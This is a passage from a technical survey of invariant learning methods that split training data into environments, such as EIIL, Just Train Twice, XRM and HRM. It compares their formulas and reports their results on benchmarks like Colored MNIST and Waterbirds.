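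The same paper tests a much simpler method, which pairs each question with a random image and penalizes the network for giving the correct answer a high score. This raised test accuracy on "other" questions from 45.96% to 47.95%. The best version of unshuffling, which updates the features and the classifiers in turn, raised it from 43.33% to 48.06%. The final scores are almost equal, so much of unshuffling's larger gain may reflect its weaker baseline. The comparison is not quite even, because the simpler method's results come from the training epoch with the highest test accuracy, whereas Teney and colleagues chose the epoch using held-out training data. Accuracy on familiar questions fell by 0.8 points with unshuffling and by 2.3 points with the simpler method. The paper reuses the published unshuffling figures and does not replicate them.

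### Rephrased questions and merged datasets

GQA is a dataset of questions that a program generated from descriptions of images. About 17% of the training questions in its balanced version come with up to three rephrasings, such as "Is there a fence in the scene?" and "Do you see a fence?". Teney and colleagues built four environments with the same images and answers, varying the wording of each question between them where rephrasings were available. The environments therefore differ only in wording, which should not affect the answer.

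| Training questions | Ordinary training | Rephrasings added to the pool | Rephrasings as environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 | 28.42% | 27.69% | 32.91% |
| About 188,000 | 43.99% | 43.85% | 45.01% |

Both ways of using the rephrasings put the same questions in every training batch, so the extra text alone does not explain the gain. But the gain shrank from 4.5 points to 1.0 as the data grew, and it was not noticeable on the full dataset. Teney and colleagues think the full dataset already covers the possible wordings so well that the rephrasings add nothing.

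The third experiment used an existing partition. Researchers often add questions from the Visual Genome dataset to VQA v2 to get more training data. Treating the two sources as separate environments raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 63.32% with pooled data to 63.80%. The standard deviations over repeated runs were 0.35 and 0.17 points, so the improvement is small relative to the noise. On Visual Genome's own validation questions, accuracy fell from 61.20% to 60.54%. Both tests use questions like those in training, so they provide little evidence about performance under new conditions.

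### What makes a partition useful or harmful

In a useful partition, the spurious relations differ between environments while the invariant ones stay the same. Splitting a dataset into random halves leaves the spurious relations about the same in each half. Different distributions are not enough either, as *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) notes about its own requirement that environments vary. For example, hospitals might differ in the age of their patients while the same misleading mark appears on the X-rays of sick patients in all of them.

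The question-type partition is weak by this standard. Suppose one environment contains all the "What sport" questions and another all the "What color" questions. A classifier that recognizes the question type can answer "tennis" to the first and "white" to the second, and these may be the best possible guesses in both environments. The invariance condition doesn't rule out this classifier, because each question type occurs in only one environment. Dividing the data between two groups of annotators with different favourite sports would be better, because the same kind of question would have a different usual answer in each group, and no single guess would be best for both.

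Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) reach a similar verdict in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* They point out that assigning clusters of a spurious feature to environments at random, as Teney and colleagues did, does not guarantee that the environments expose every spurious relation or that each label is equally common in all of them.

Question types may have helped because the classifiers for environments without sport questions rarely learn to answer "tennis", so averaging all the classifiers weakens that tendency. This would fit the result for random environments, where every classifier learns the same tendencies. The explanation doesn't require the network to have found invariant features, although the experiment doesn't rule that out.

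Splits that depend on the label can do more harm than a useless split, because they can make an invariant feature look spurious. Suppose someone divides the Colored MNIST images so that label 1 makes up 80% of one environment and 20% of the other, without regard to shape or colour. When an image's shape indicates label 1, that label is correct 92% of the time in the first environment and 43% in the second, compared with 75% in both original environments. An invariance penalty would then push the network away from shape, the feature it should keep.

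Some splits that use the label are harmless. For example, someone could put the images whose colour matches their label in one environment and the rest in another. If both labels remain equally common in each, shape is still right 75% of the time in both environments, while colour is always right in one and always wrong in the other. This contrast is more revealing than the original one, where colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. But this split requires knowing that colour is the spurious feature, and someone who knows that could remove the colour from the images instead.

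Chen and colleagues tested how much label frequencies matter, using a version of Colored MNIST with two spurious features, colour and an added patch. They formed the groups from the true spurious features and weighted the examples so that labels were equally common in each group. IRM then reached 70.2% accuracy on the test set, where the best possible rule based on shape scores about 75%. When they unbalanced the weights by halving the estimated share of one label, accuracy fell to 59.4%. They used test data to help choose the settings for both results, so the difference between the scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

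Experiments with text support the same conclusion. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) built environments in which misleading cues varied in a controlled way and found that IRM consistently beat ERM in new conditions when the text determined the label. When the label shaped the text, IRM succeeded if the share of each class stayed stable. The paper concludes that success depends most on whether the environments reveal the cue as unstable while the real relation holds. It leaves naturally occurring environments to future work, so the result doesn't show that practitioners could find such a partition in ordinary data.

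Teney and colleagues tried clustering the VQA-CP training data by answer, by image features and by combinations of these with the questions, but accuracy did not improve on either familiar or new data. Clustering by answer is an extreme split on the label, since each classifier is trained on only a narrow range of answers. On GQA, they used samples from the balanced and unbalanced versions of the dataset as two environments, and accuracy fell.

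Dates are often a safer basis for dividing data, because the label cannot influence when someone collected the example. *Era Splitting* (2023) applies this idea to gradient-boosted decision trees, which normally pool all the data to choose each split. It gives every example an integer for its environment, or "era", and considers each era separately when choosing a split.

More periods are not always better, because a relation that holds this year may not have held ten years ago. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) suggests that learning from only the recent past could leave more features that are invariant and relevant to the near future. Discarding the older data would waste examples, so one version of the paper's method trains on all the data but applies the invariance penalty only to selected environments.

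In 2020, Teney and colleagues argued that the benefit of separate environments comes from the knowledge used to create them, citing an unsuccessful early attempt to find environments automatically. Later results weaken that argument. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) reports that on Colored MNIST, IRM had higher test accuracy with environments inferred by an algorithm than with the original hand-made ones.

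## Inferring environments from the mistakes of a first model

Teney and colleagues said that a 2020 workshop version of Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) had failed "even on toy data". But Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) reported in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that the method worked.

Creager's thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, explains that ordinary training tends to learn spurious features, so a model trained this way can help locate the examples where those features fail. EIIL uses such a model for this purpose.

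### How EIIL finds a partition

EIIL first trains a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM, and freezes it. It then gives each training example a number qᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that the example belongs to the first of two environments. The probability for the second environment is 1 − qᵢ. These numbers start at random, and gradient ascent adjusts them to maximize

|d/dw R̃₁(w·Φ̃)| + |d/dw R̃₂(w·Φ̃)| at w = 1

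where Φ̃ is the frozen model and R̃₁ is the loss in the first environment, with each example weighted by its probability of belonging there:

R̃₁(w·Φ̃) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ ℓ(w·Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ)

R̃₂ uses 1 − qᵢ instead. EIIL then draws an environment for each example from these probabilities and trains a new model from scratch with IRM, group DRO or another method that needs environments.

IRMv1 penalizes these same derivatives, changing the predictor to make them small in fixed environments. EIIL instead keeps the predictor fixed and changes the environments to make the derivatives large. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updates to the predictor and the environments, but found no benefit.

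With two classes and cross-entropy loss, one can work out the best partition by hand. Each example contributes z(p − y) to the derivative, where z is the reference model's log-odds output, p is its probability for label 1, and y is the true label, 0 or 1. The contribution is negative when the model classifies the example correctly and positive when it does not. If an environment contains both kinds of example, their contributions partly cancel. The objective is therefore largest when one environment contains all the examples the reference model classifies correctly and the other contains all those it misclassifies.

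### The partition of Colored MNIST

A network trained with ERM on the pooled Colored MNIST data predicts mostly from colour, which matches the label in 85% of images. Suppose the reference model uses colour alone and gives label 1 a probability of 85% for red images and 15% for green ones. Each image whose colour matches its label then contributes −0.26 to the derivative, and every other image contributes +1.47.

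The next table compares several ways of dividing the images. The penalty is this reference model's IRMv1 penalty. The last column shows how much the frequency of label 1 differs between the two environments among images of the same colour. Creager and colleagues call this difference the sufficiency gap, and it can be at most 1.

| Partition | Average derivatives | Penalty | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
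| Random halves | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original environments | +0.09 and −0.09 | 0.015 | 0.1 |
| Colour matches label, or does not | −0.26 and +1.47 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Label 1, or label 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing the images by whether colour matches the label makes the penalty about 150 times larger than in the original environments. A person would need to know that colour is spurious to make this partition, but EIIL can infer it from the mistakes of a reference model that relies on colour.

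### The binning shortcut

Optimizing one number per example takes longer on large datasets, so Creager and colleagues also describe a shortcut. It groups examples with similar reference outputs into bins, then puts the examples in each bin with one label in the first environment and the rest in the second. Examples with nearly the same output then always have opposite labels in the two environments, which violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible.

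The shortcut does not specify which environment each label goes to within a bin. A very confident reference model fills only two bins, one for examples it assigns to label 1 and one for those it assigns to label 0. If the first environment gets the label-1 examples from the first bin and the label-0 examples from the second, it contains exactly the examples the model classified correctly, and the other environment contains the mistakes. If it gets the label-1 examples from both bins, the partition separates the examples by label, and no useful feature can be invariant.

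The sufficiency gap doesn't distinguish these two cases, as the table shows, but the IRMv1 penalty does. Creager and colleagues offer a proof that separating the labels also maximizes the penalty, but the proof squares each bin's contribution separately. The actual penalty squares the total, so contributions from different bins can cancel. The shortcut therefore needs an additional rule to choose the useful partition. In the one experiment where Creager and colleagues relied on the shortcut, the resulting environments corresponded to the reference model's correct and incorrect predictions.

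### Results on images and comments

| Test | ERM | EIIL | Method with given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL came within seven points of 75%, the accuracy of the best rule based on shape. Its lead over IRM is small compared with the standard deviations of both results, which exceed two points. Creager and colleagues call such results optimistic because the experiments reused settings that earlier researchers had chosen using some validation data.

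Most birds in the Waterbirds training data appear on their usual background. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, and only 56 of these waterbirds are on land. In the test that Creager and colleagues describe, all four combinations of bird and background are equally common, so a classifier that relies on the background does badly on the two combinations where the background is unusual for the bird.

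This dataset is difficult for EIIL because a fully trained network makes no mistakes on the training data from which to infer environments. Creager and colleagues found that reference models worked better when training stopped early, probably because a network learns easy features such as background colour first. Most of the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water then ended up in the same inferred environment. Group DRO trained on the inferred environments closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO trained on the true groups. Average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

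CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. In the training data, comments that mention certain demographic groups are more often toxic, so a model trained with ERM tends to misclassify harmless comments that mention them. The test combines the two labels with mentions of eight identities, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Creager and colleagues used the binning shortcut for this training set of 269,038 comments. EIIL's gain of 5.4 points came with a 1.5-point drop in average accuracy.

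This gain is weaker evidence that EIIL found useful environments. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) note that simply balancing the two labels does about as well on CivilComments as group DRO with group labels. An algorithm could therefore improve worst-group accuracy by giving more weight to the rarer label, even if it had not isolated the comments that mention an identity.

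Creager and colleagues also built a test from 48,842 US census records, in which a model predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000. They altered the data so that subgroups defined by race and sex predicted the label in training, and reversed this relation in the test data. There, ERM was right 31.1% of the time and EIIL 78.8%. An earlier method, which trains a second model to give more weight to examples with high losses, reached 61.3%.

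### When the reference model learns the right feature

If the reference model already relies on the invariant feature, EIIL will separate the examples where that feature predicts the label correctly from those where it doesn't. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. With few flips, shape predicts the pooled labels better than colour does, and ERM learns shape.

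The following table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in the inferred environments, if the reference model follows its better feature every time:

| Flipped labels | Reference model follows | Shape right in each environment | Colour right in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Colour | 75% and 75% | 100% and 0% |
| 5% | Shape | 100% and 0% | 85% and 85% |

With 5% of labels flipped, shape looks spurious and colour looks invariant. An invariant learner would therefore discard shape and predict from colour, which gives the wrong label 90% of the time in the test environment. Later work proved more generally that assigning examples to environments one by one can break the invariance of a feature the learner should keep.

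The experimental results match this calculation. Above 20% label noise, EIIL matched or exceeded IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-written rule that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the failures came from the reference model.

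The noise test also helps explain why EIIL's success doesn't refute Teney and colleagues' argument that useful partitions depend on outside knowledge. The pooled data still don't show which feature is spurious, so EIIL assumes that the first model relies mainly on a feature the final model should ignore. This assumption can hold even if the labels are accurate. On Waterbirds, for example, the bird determines the label, but a partly trained network still makes most of its mistakes on images with misleading backgrounds.

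### Other uses of a first model's mistakes

Several other methods start from the same idea. They differ in what they take from the first model and in what they do with it:

| Method | Taken from the first model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | How each example changes the IRMv1 derivative | Two environments for a new model |
| Learning from Failure | Each example's loss throughout training | Example weights for a second network |
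| Just Train Twice | A list of misclassified training examples | Extra copies of them in a second training run |
| FEED | Which examples it gets right, updated every epoch | Two environments for a new model |
| XRM | Mistakes, including those on data it did not train on | Two environments for a new model |
| ProME | How strongly its features support each label | Two environments for the same model |

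Published scores for these methods are hard to compare because even the baselines differ between papers. On Waterbirds, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 60.3% in the EIIL paper and 72.6% in the Just Train Twice paper. Group DRO with true group labels scores 84.6% and 91.4%, respectively.

### Weighting the examples

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks side by side, one meant to learn the spurious feature and one meant to avoid it. Nam, Cha and colleagues first asked when a misleading correlation does harm. They used a version of Colored MNIST where each digit usually appears in its own colour. When 99% of training images followed this pattern, a network trained to recognize digits was right 50.3% of the time on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% when it was trained without the pattern. But a network trained to recognize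 colours was hardly affected by the correlation with digits and scored 99.97%. The correlation hurt only when the misleading feature was easier to learn than the intended one.

Nam and colleagues also tracked the losses during training. The loss quickly fell towards zero on images where colour and digit matched. On the exceptions, it rose at first and began to fall only once the model had nearly learned the other images. The exceptions are therefore easiest to recognize early in training, which fits the results with EIIL on Waterbirds.

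To keep the first network in this early state, Nam and colleagues train it with generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the probability that the network gives the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example at p = 0.9 but only 0.20 at p = 0.1. Training therefore gives more weight to examples the network already fits well and much less to the exceptions.

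The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

(loss of first network) / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

Examples count most when only the first network has a high loss on them. If the first network's loss is 3 and the second's is 1, the weight is 0.75. If the losses are 0.1 and 1, it is 0.09. When 99.5% of the training images followed the colour pattern, this weighting raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO reached 59.7%, even though it had labels for the spurious feature.

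Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, is a simpler method. It trains an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and lists the training examples the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on all the data, with each listed example repeated a fixed number of times. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 78.0% for Learning from Failure in the same comparison. Over four datasets, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. These results depend on choosing the settings with a validation set that has group labels.

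The list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). They made up 19.1% of the listed images, compared with 1.2% of the training set. But more than half of the listed images were of waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassified these because waterbirds are rare. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so some of the benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between the two labels.

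Worst-group accuracy depended little on which individual images were on the list. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86%. Updating the list every ten epochs from the second network's mistakes, instead of keeping it fixed, reduced accuracy more, to 77.1%.

The number of repetitions must also be chosen carefully. In the Colored MNIST data used for IRM, if the first model follows colour, repeating its mistakes about 5.7 times makes colour right half the time, so it no longer helps predict the label. Repeating them 20 times makes colour wrong in 78% of the examples, and a network could then learn the reversed colour rule. Partitioning the data avoids this choice, although the invariance penalty still needs a weight.

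### Making the first model worse

EIIL and Just Train Twice both use an ordinary network and rely on stopping its training at the right time. FEED, short for "frustratingly easy environment discovery", instead trains its reference model with generalized cross-entropy. It randomly splits the data into two equal sets and trains the model on only the first. After every epoch, it moves all the examples the model gets right into the first set and all the others into the second. The model therefore trains on a set made up increasingly of examples that fit the spurious feature, and has little chance to memorize the exceptions.

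On Colored MNIST, FEED's environments separated the images exactly by whether colour matched the label, which gives the maximum sufficiency gap of 1. Colour matched the label in about 93% of the images in one of EIIL's environments and 9% in the other. FEED found the same partition when only 10% of the labels were flipped, a setting in which shape predicts the label better than colour does and EIIL did not find useful environments. On Waterbirds, FEED put 50 of the 56 waterbirds with land backgrounds in the second environment, and most of the other six had backgrounds that looked like water.

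FEED still requires the spurious feature to be easy to learn. One test replaced colour with a small square in a corner of the image, which is harder than colour to distinguish from the strokes of a digit. FEED found useful environments in this test, but a version that used ordinary cross-entropy divided the images by label.

XRM, or cross-risk minimization, is another way to get a model that relies on the spurious feature. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) shows why choosing when to stop training the first model is a problem. In its Waterbirds experiment, an earlier approach reached a worst-group accuracy of 79% if training of the first model stopped at the best moment and 68% if it did not. Finding that moment requires validation data with environment labels, which these methods are supposed to replace.

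XRM trains two networks, called twins, on random halves of the data. Each twin makes predictions for the half it has not seen, where it cannot have memorized the labels. If a twin confidently predicts the wrong label for an unseen image, XRM may replace the image's training label with that prediction. With two classes, the probability of replacement at each step is 2p − 1, where p is the twin's confidence. A mistake made with 90% confidence therefore has an 80% chance of replacing the true label. The other twin then trains on the changed label, and the two increasingly reinforce each other's reliance on the spurious feature.

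Afterwards, XRM puts every example whose original label either twin gets wrong in one environment and the rest in the other. It chooses whichever twin settings leave the most labels changed at the end of training, so it never needs environment labels.

Group DRO with XRM's environments reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds, against 88.0% with human labels. Over four datasets, it averaged 79.4% with XRM's environments and 81.4% with human labels. A preprint of the same work, *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023), reports 88.1% on Waterbirds and an average of 80.4%, against 86.5% and 80.5% with human labels. In both versions, XRM comes close to human labels on these datasets.

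On Colored MNIST, Group DRO scored 10.2% with the original environments and 69.5% with XRM's. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both original environments, so minimizing the error in the worst one still produces a model that relies on colour. XRM puts the images with misleading colours in a separate environment, where relying on colour fails completely.

Pezeshki and colleagues also applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs without environment labels. The planes that the twins recognized were mostly in blue skies and the deer on green landscapes, while those they missed had less typical backgrounds. The partition can therefore reveal a possible spurious feature that a person didn't know to look for. But XRM shares EIIL's central assumption that the feature worth keeping is harder to learn than the spurious one. In versions of Colored MNIST where colour is the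 feature to keep, ordinary ERM is the better choice.

### Partitions from the model being trained

All the environments described so far come from a separate first model, whose features may differ from those of the final one. ProME, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, published in August 2026, derives them from the model it is training. After a short period of ordinary training, it computes the average feature vector of each class, called a prototype. It then measures how much more similar each example is to the prototype of its own class than to that of the other class:

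margin = cos(features, own prototype) − cos(features, other prototype)

ProME puts examples with margins at or below the median in one environment and the rest in the other. It then continues training the same model with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties. In a second stage, it freezes several saved versions of the network, fits a new last layer to each using validation data with group labels, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy.

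A median split produces environments of nearly equal size, but it cannot isolate a small group. About 5% of the Waterbirds training images have a mismatched background. Even if all of them fell in the low-margin half, they would make up only about 10% of it, so the background would still match the label in about 90% of the images in that half and in all of the images in the other. Splitting the data into correct predictions and mistakes could produce a much larger contrast.

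ProME reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its average over these and a dataset of celebrity photographs was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method in the comparison that also used labelled validation groups to fit a classifier. Controlled experiments on Waterbirds suggest that the partition contributed little to the final scores:

| Version of the first stage | Before refitting the last layer | After refitting |
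|---|---|---|
| Margins from the model in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Margins from a separate frozen model | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| Losses instead of margins | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |

Inferring the environments from the model being trained gave a ten-point advantage, but this disappeared once the last layer of every version was refitted. Removing the invariance penalty also made no clear difference after refitting, even though the environments have no effect on training without it. On CivilComments, the final scores of the four versions were within 0.34 points of one another. An earlier method, which infers no environments and only refits the last layer of an ordinary network on labelled groups, scores 92.9% on Waterbirds, almost the same as ProME.

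## Inferring environments by clustering or by repeated re-assignment

EIIL and similar methods depend on the mistakes of a first model, which change with how long that model is trained. Other methods cluster examples by their features or revise the partition while the final model is being trained.

### Hidden subclasses within a label

The label "collapsed lung" covers both patients with a chest drain, the usual treatment, and patients without one. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) cites an X-ray classifier that did substantially worse on the patients without a drain, who matter most because they may not have been diagnosed yet. The paper's method, GEORGE, is designed to find such subclasses when they are unlabelled.

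GEORGE first trains an ordinary network and records the output of its second-to-last layer for every example. It compresses these features to a few dimensions and clusters them within each label. It then trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as the groups.

The method assumes that each subclass forms a Gaussian cloud in some feature space, and that the first network's features resemble that space. Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect this for subclasses on which the network's accuracy differs. If two subclasses of one label had identical features, the network would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy means that their features differ. Suppose the network is right on 97% of one subclass and 60% of another, and the two are equally common. Assigning an example to the first subclass if the network is right and to the second if it is wrong would be correct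 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Standard clustering methods such as k-means often missed small clusters, which are frequently the rare subclasses with low accuracy. GEORGE therefore splits its initial clusters further and filters out splits that look spurious. On four image tasks, it reduced the error rate in the worst subclass by 22% on average, while group DRO with the true subclass labels reduced it by 51%. In some cases, clustering the features of a large pretrained model instead nearly matched the result with true labels.

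GEORGE's clusters would not work as environments for IRM. Every example in a cluster has the same label, so the best classifier for that cluster ignores the image.

### Subsets with weakly correlated features

Liao, Wu and Yan (2022), in *Decorr*, ignore the labels altogether when they divide the data. Their method looks for a subset in which the input features are nearly uncorrelated. It gives each example a weight between 0.1 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize

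Σᵢⱼ (rᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² + λ(w̄ − 1/k)²

Here rᵢⱼ is the weighted correlation between features i and j, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The second term keeps the average weight w̄ near 1/k, where k is the chosen number of environments. Each example then joins the first environment with probability equal to its weight. Decorr repeats the procedure on the remaining examples until it has k environments.

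The X₁–Y–X₂ example shows why low correlation might help. The correlation between the cause X₁ and the gauge X₂ is σ/√(2σ² + 1), which is 0.69 at σ² = 10 and 0.29 at σ² = 0.1. At the lower noise level, the best regression puts a weight of 0.91 on the cause and 0.09 on the gauge. Decorr thus assumes that spurious features cause much of the correlation among the inputs. If two invariant features were strongly correlated, it would separate examples according to those features instead.

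This argument is incomplete because selecting examples by their inputs alone doesn't change the expected label for any given input. The most accurate predictor on the pooled data therefore remains optimal in every inferred environment, and IRM with unlimited data and a flexible model would choose it, including its use of the gauge. Any benefit must come from limited data, imperfect optimization or a model too simple to represent that predictor. Liao and colleagues tested a linear model on data pooled from two noise levels, where the best predictor is not linear. The mean squared error of the estimated coefficients was 0.09 to 0.16 with Decorr, about 0.28 with ERM and 0.02 with IRM given the true environments.

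Ignoring the labels has an advantage on noisy data. If two people have the same recorded characteristics but different outcomes by chance, a method that uses the labels may put them in different environments, and an invariance penalty would then respond to noise.

### One round of heterogeneous risk minimization

Inferring useful environments and identifying spurious features each depend on the other. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (HRM; Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) starts with a rough partition of the data, then alternates between improving the partition and improving the identification of spurious features. It initially treats every input feature as potentially spurious.

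A round begins by fitting K regressions that predict the label from the features currently treated as spurious. If ψᵢ holds those features for example i, the regressions minimize

−(1/N) Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ hⱼ(ψᵢ, yᵢ)

where hⱼ is a Gaussian density centred on the prediction of regression j, and qⱼ is the share of the data that belongs to it. HRM alternates between estimating which regression each example belongs to and refitting the regressions. It then draws an environment for each example from the estimated probabilities.

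Suppose one regression predicts y = v and the other y = −v, each accounts for half the examples, and the noise has variance 1. An example with v = 2 and y = 2 has a 99.97% probability of belonging to the first regression. For v = 0.1 and y = 0.1, the probability is only 50.5%, because both regressions fit almost equally well.

Next, HRM trains a predictor on these environments. A mask with values between 0 and 1 controls how much of each feature the predictor receives. The objective adds two penalties to the average loss, one for differences between the environments' gradients and one for the number of features kept. The features the mask discards become the spurious features for the next round of clustering.

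In one simulation with five invariant and five spurious features, repeating the rounds reduced the error in the hardest test environment from 0.533 after a single round to 0.335 after the full procedure. The error was 0.980 for ERM and 0.504 for IRM with the recorded environments.

Recorded environments can also be too coarse. Liu and colleagues imagine photographs of cats and dogs, each signed by one of two photographers. In both recorded environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, but a different photographer signs most of the cat pictures in each. Comparing the two environments therefore shows that the signature is spurious, but not that the background is. Splitting each environment into images with typical backgrounds and images with exceptional ones would reveal both.

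HRM requires the invariant and spurious features to be in separate columns of the data, and its accuracy stays near chance in a test that mixes them. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) extends HRM to neural networks with a method called KerHRM. It represents each input by the gradient of the untrained network's output with respect to the network's weights. Training a very wide network is approximately a linear regression on these gradients. KerHRM compresses each gradient to between 10 and 25 numbers.

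After each round, KerHRM removes the direction θ that the invariant predictor uses. An input with compressed features u becomes

u − (u·θ)θ/‖θ‖²

The next round of clustering uses what remains. Another penalty pushes the actual network towards θ. On a version of Colored MNIST with 20% of labels flipped, test accuracy was 29.6% after one round and 64.8% after the full procedure, compared with 28.2% for HRM.

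### EDNIL's conditions for a useful partition

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, call their method EDNIL. It aims for two conditions that they take from *ZIN* (2022):

H(Y | X_c) = H(Y | X_c, E)
H(Y | X_v) − H(Y | X_v, E) > 0

H measures the remaining uncertainty about the label Y, X_c is the invariant features, X_v is the spurious features, and E is the inferred environment. Knowing E should reduce the uncertainty about Y given X_v, but not given X_c.

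For the original Colored MNIST, where 25% of labels are flipped, the uncertainties in bits are:

| Partition | Given shape and environment | Given colour and environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 | 0.610 |
| Original environments | 0.811 | 0.595 |
| Colour matches label, or does not | 0.811 | 0 |
| Label 1, or label 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original environments satisfy both conditions, but knowing the environment removes only about 0.015 bits of the uncertainty about the label that remains once colour is known. Dividing the images by whether colour matches the label removes all of that uncertainty, while dividing them by label violates the condition on shape.

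EDNIL uses one network with a shared feature extractor and several output heads, one for each environment. If ℓₑ is the loss of head e on an example, the probability that the example belongs to that environment is

exp(−ℓₑ/τ) / Σₑ′ exp(−ℓₑ′/τ)

where a smaller τ makes the assignments sharper. A separate model then trains with IRMv1 on the most probable environments, and environments with more confident assignments get more weight.

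Three loss terms then train EDNIL's heads. The diversification term makes each example's best head fit it better and the other heads fit it worse. The second term keeps the share of each label similar across environments. The third penalizes partitions where the current invariant model's loss differs between environments, which discourages splitting the data by a feature that the model should keep.

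Huang and colleagues tested these terms on census data altered much as in the EIIL test. EDNIL scored 77.5%, against 40.7% for ERM. Without the label term it scored 41.3%, because the inferred environments merely split the data by label. Without the term based on the invariant model, it scored 72.5%. The method assumes that only the relation between the spurious features and the label changes across environments, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of real data.

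### Assigning trajectories by prediction error

*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents DynaInfer, which applies repeated re-assignment to dynamical systems, such as animal populations or moving fluids. The recorded trajectories follow the same general equations with different parameters. The model has one component that all environments share and a separate component for each environment, so it learns the differences between environments instead of discarding them.

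In each round, DynaInfer assigns every trajectory to the environment whose network predicts it with the smallest error, then retrains the networks. The procedure resembles k-means, with networks in place of cluster centres. Re-assignment never increases a trajectory's error, so the total loss can't rise if retraining finds the best parameters. The procedure can still stop at a poor partition that neither re-assignment nor retraining alone improves.

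The mean squared test errors with one of the three base models, in thousandths, were:

| Environment labels | Predator and prey | Chemical reaction | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories together | 74.1 | 9.60 | 67.1 |
| One environment per trajectory | 0.491 | 1.65 | 41.1 |
| Random | 73.8 | 9.36 | 65.8 |
| Inferred by DynaInfer | 0.079 | 0.041 | 7.05 |
| True | 0.070 | 0.134 | 6.55 |

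The inferred labels converged to the true ones during training. Labels are easier to infer for trajectories than for single examples because all the points on a trajectory share an environment. In the earlier example with two regressions, one point at v = 0.1 was almost uninformative, but 100 such points with independent noise, known to come from the same regression, would typically raise the probability of the correct regression to about 88%.

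### Creating environments by transforming the data

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, don't assign existing examples to environments. Their method, UAED, learns a probability distribution over transformations of the data, such as recolouring or rotating images, and each transformation creates an environment. Training minimizes

average loss + η · invariance penalty + β · KL(Π‖Π₀)

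over both the predictor and the distribution Π. The last term measures how far Π has moved from an initial distribution Π₀. Without it, Π can drift towards transformations that make the task easy.

On Colored MNIST, UAED with an IRM penalty reached 72.3% test accuracy, compared with 66.8% for ordinary IRM. The transformation sets how often colour disagrees with the label. Under the learned distribution, this rate averaged about 35%, compared with 10% and 20% in the original environments. Without the last term, the average rate fell to 20% and test accuracy fell to 67.5%.

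Much of this gain may come from the recolouring itself. At the learned average, colour predicts the label correctly about 65% of the time and shape 75%, so even ERM could be expected to rely more on shape. The user also has to specify that UAED should vary colour. The comparison on rotated digits has a similar problem. UAED scored 94.2% against 65.8% for IRM, but UAED trained on all five test rotations, while IRM trained on only two of them.

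### Whether matching the true environments improves accuracy

For dynamical systems, the goal is to find the true environments, and DynaInfer's errors are close to those obtained with the true environment labels. GEORGE's clusters also often align with real subclasses. For invariant learning, the recorded environments may not be the best target. On Colored MNIST, KerHRM reached 64.8% accuracy and IRM with the recorded environments reached 46.8%, when neither method could use test data to choose its settings. Over successive rounds of KerHRM, the relation between colour and class label differed more between the inferred environments, and test accuracy rose as this difference grew.

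A larger difference does not guarantee higher accuracy. Liao and colleagues measured how often colour disagreed with the label in each inferred environment, on a version of Colored MNIST with 10% of labels flipped:

| Partition | Colour disagrees with label | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 43.3% |
| Random | 15% and 15% | 40.2% |
| EIIL | 30% and 14% | 77.0% |
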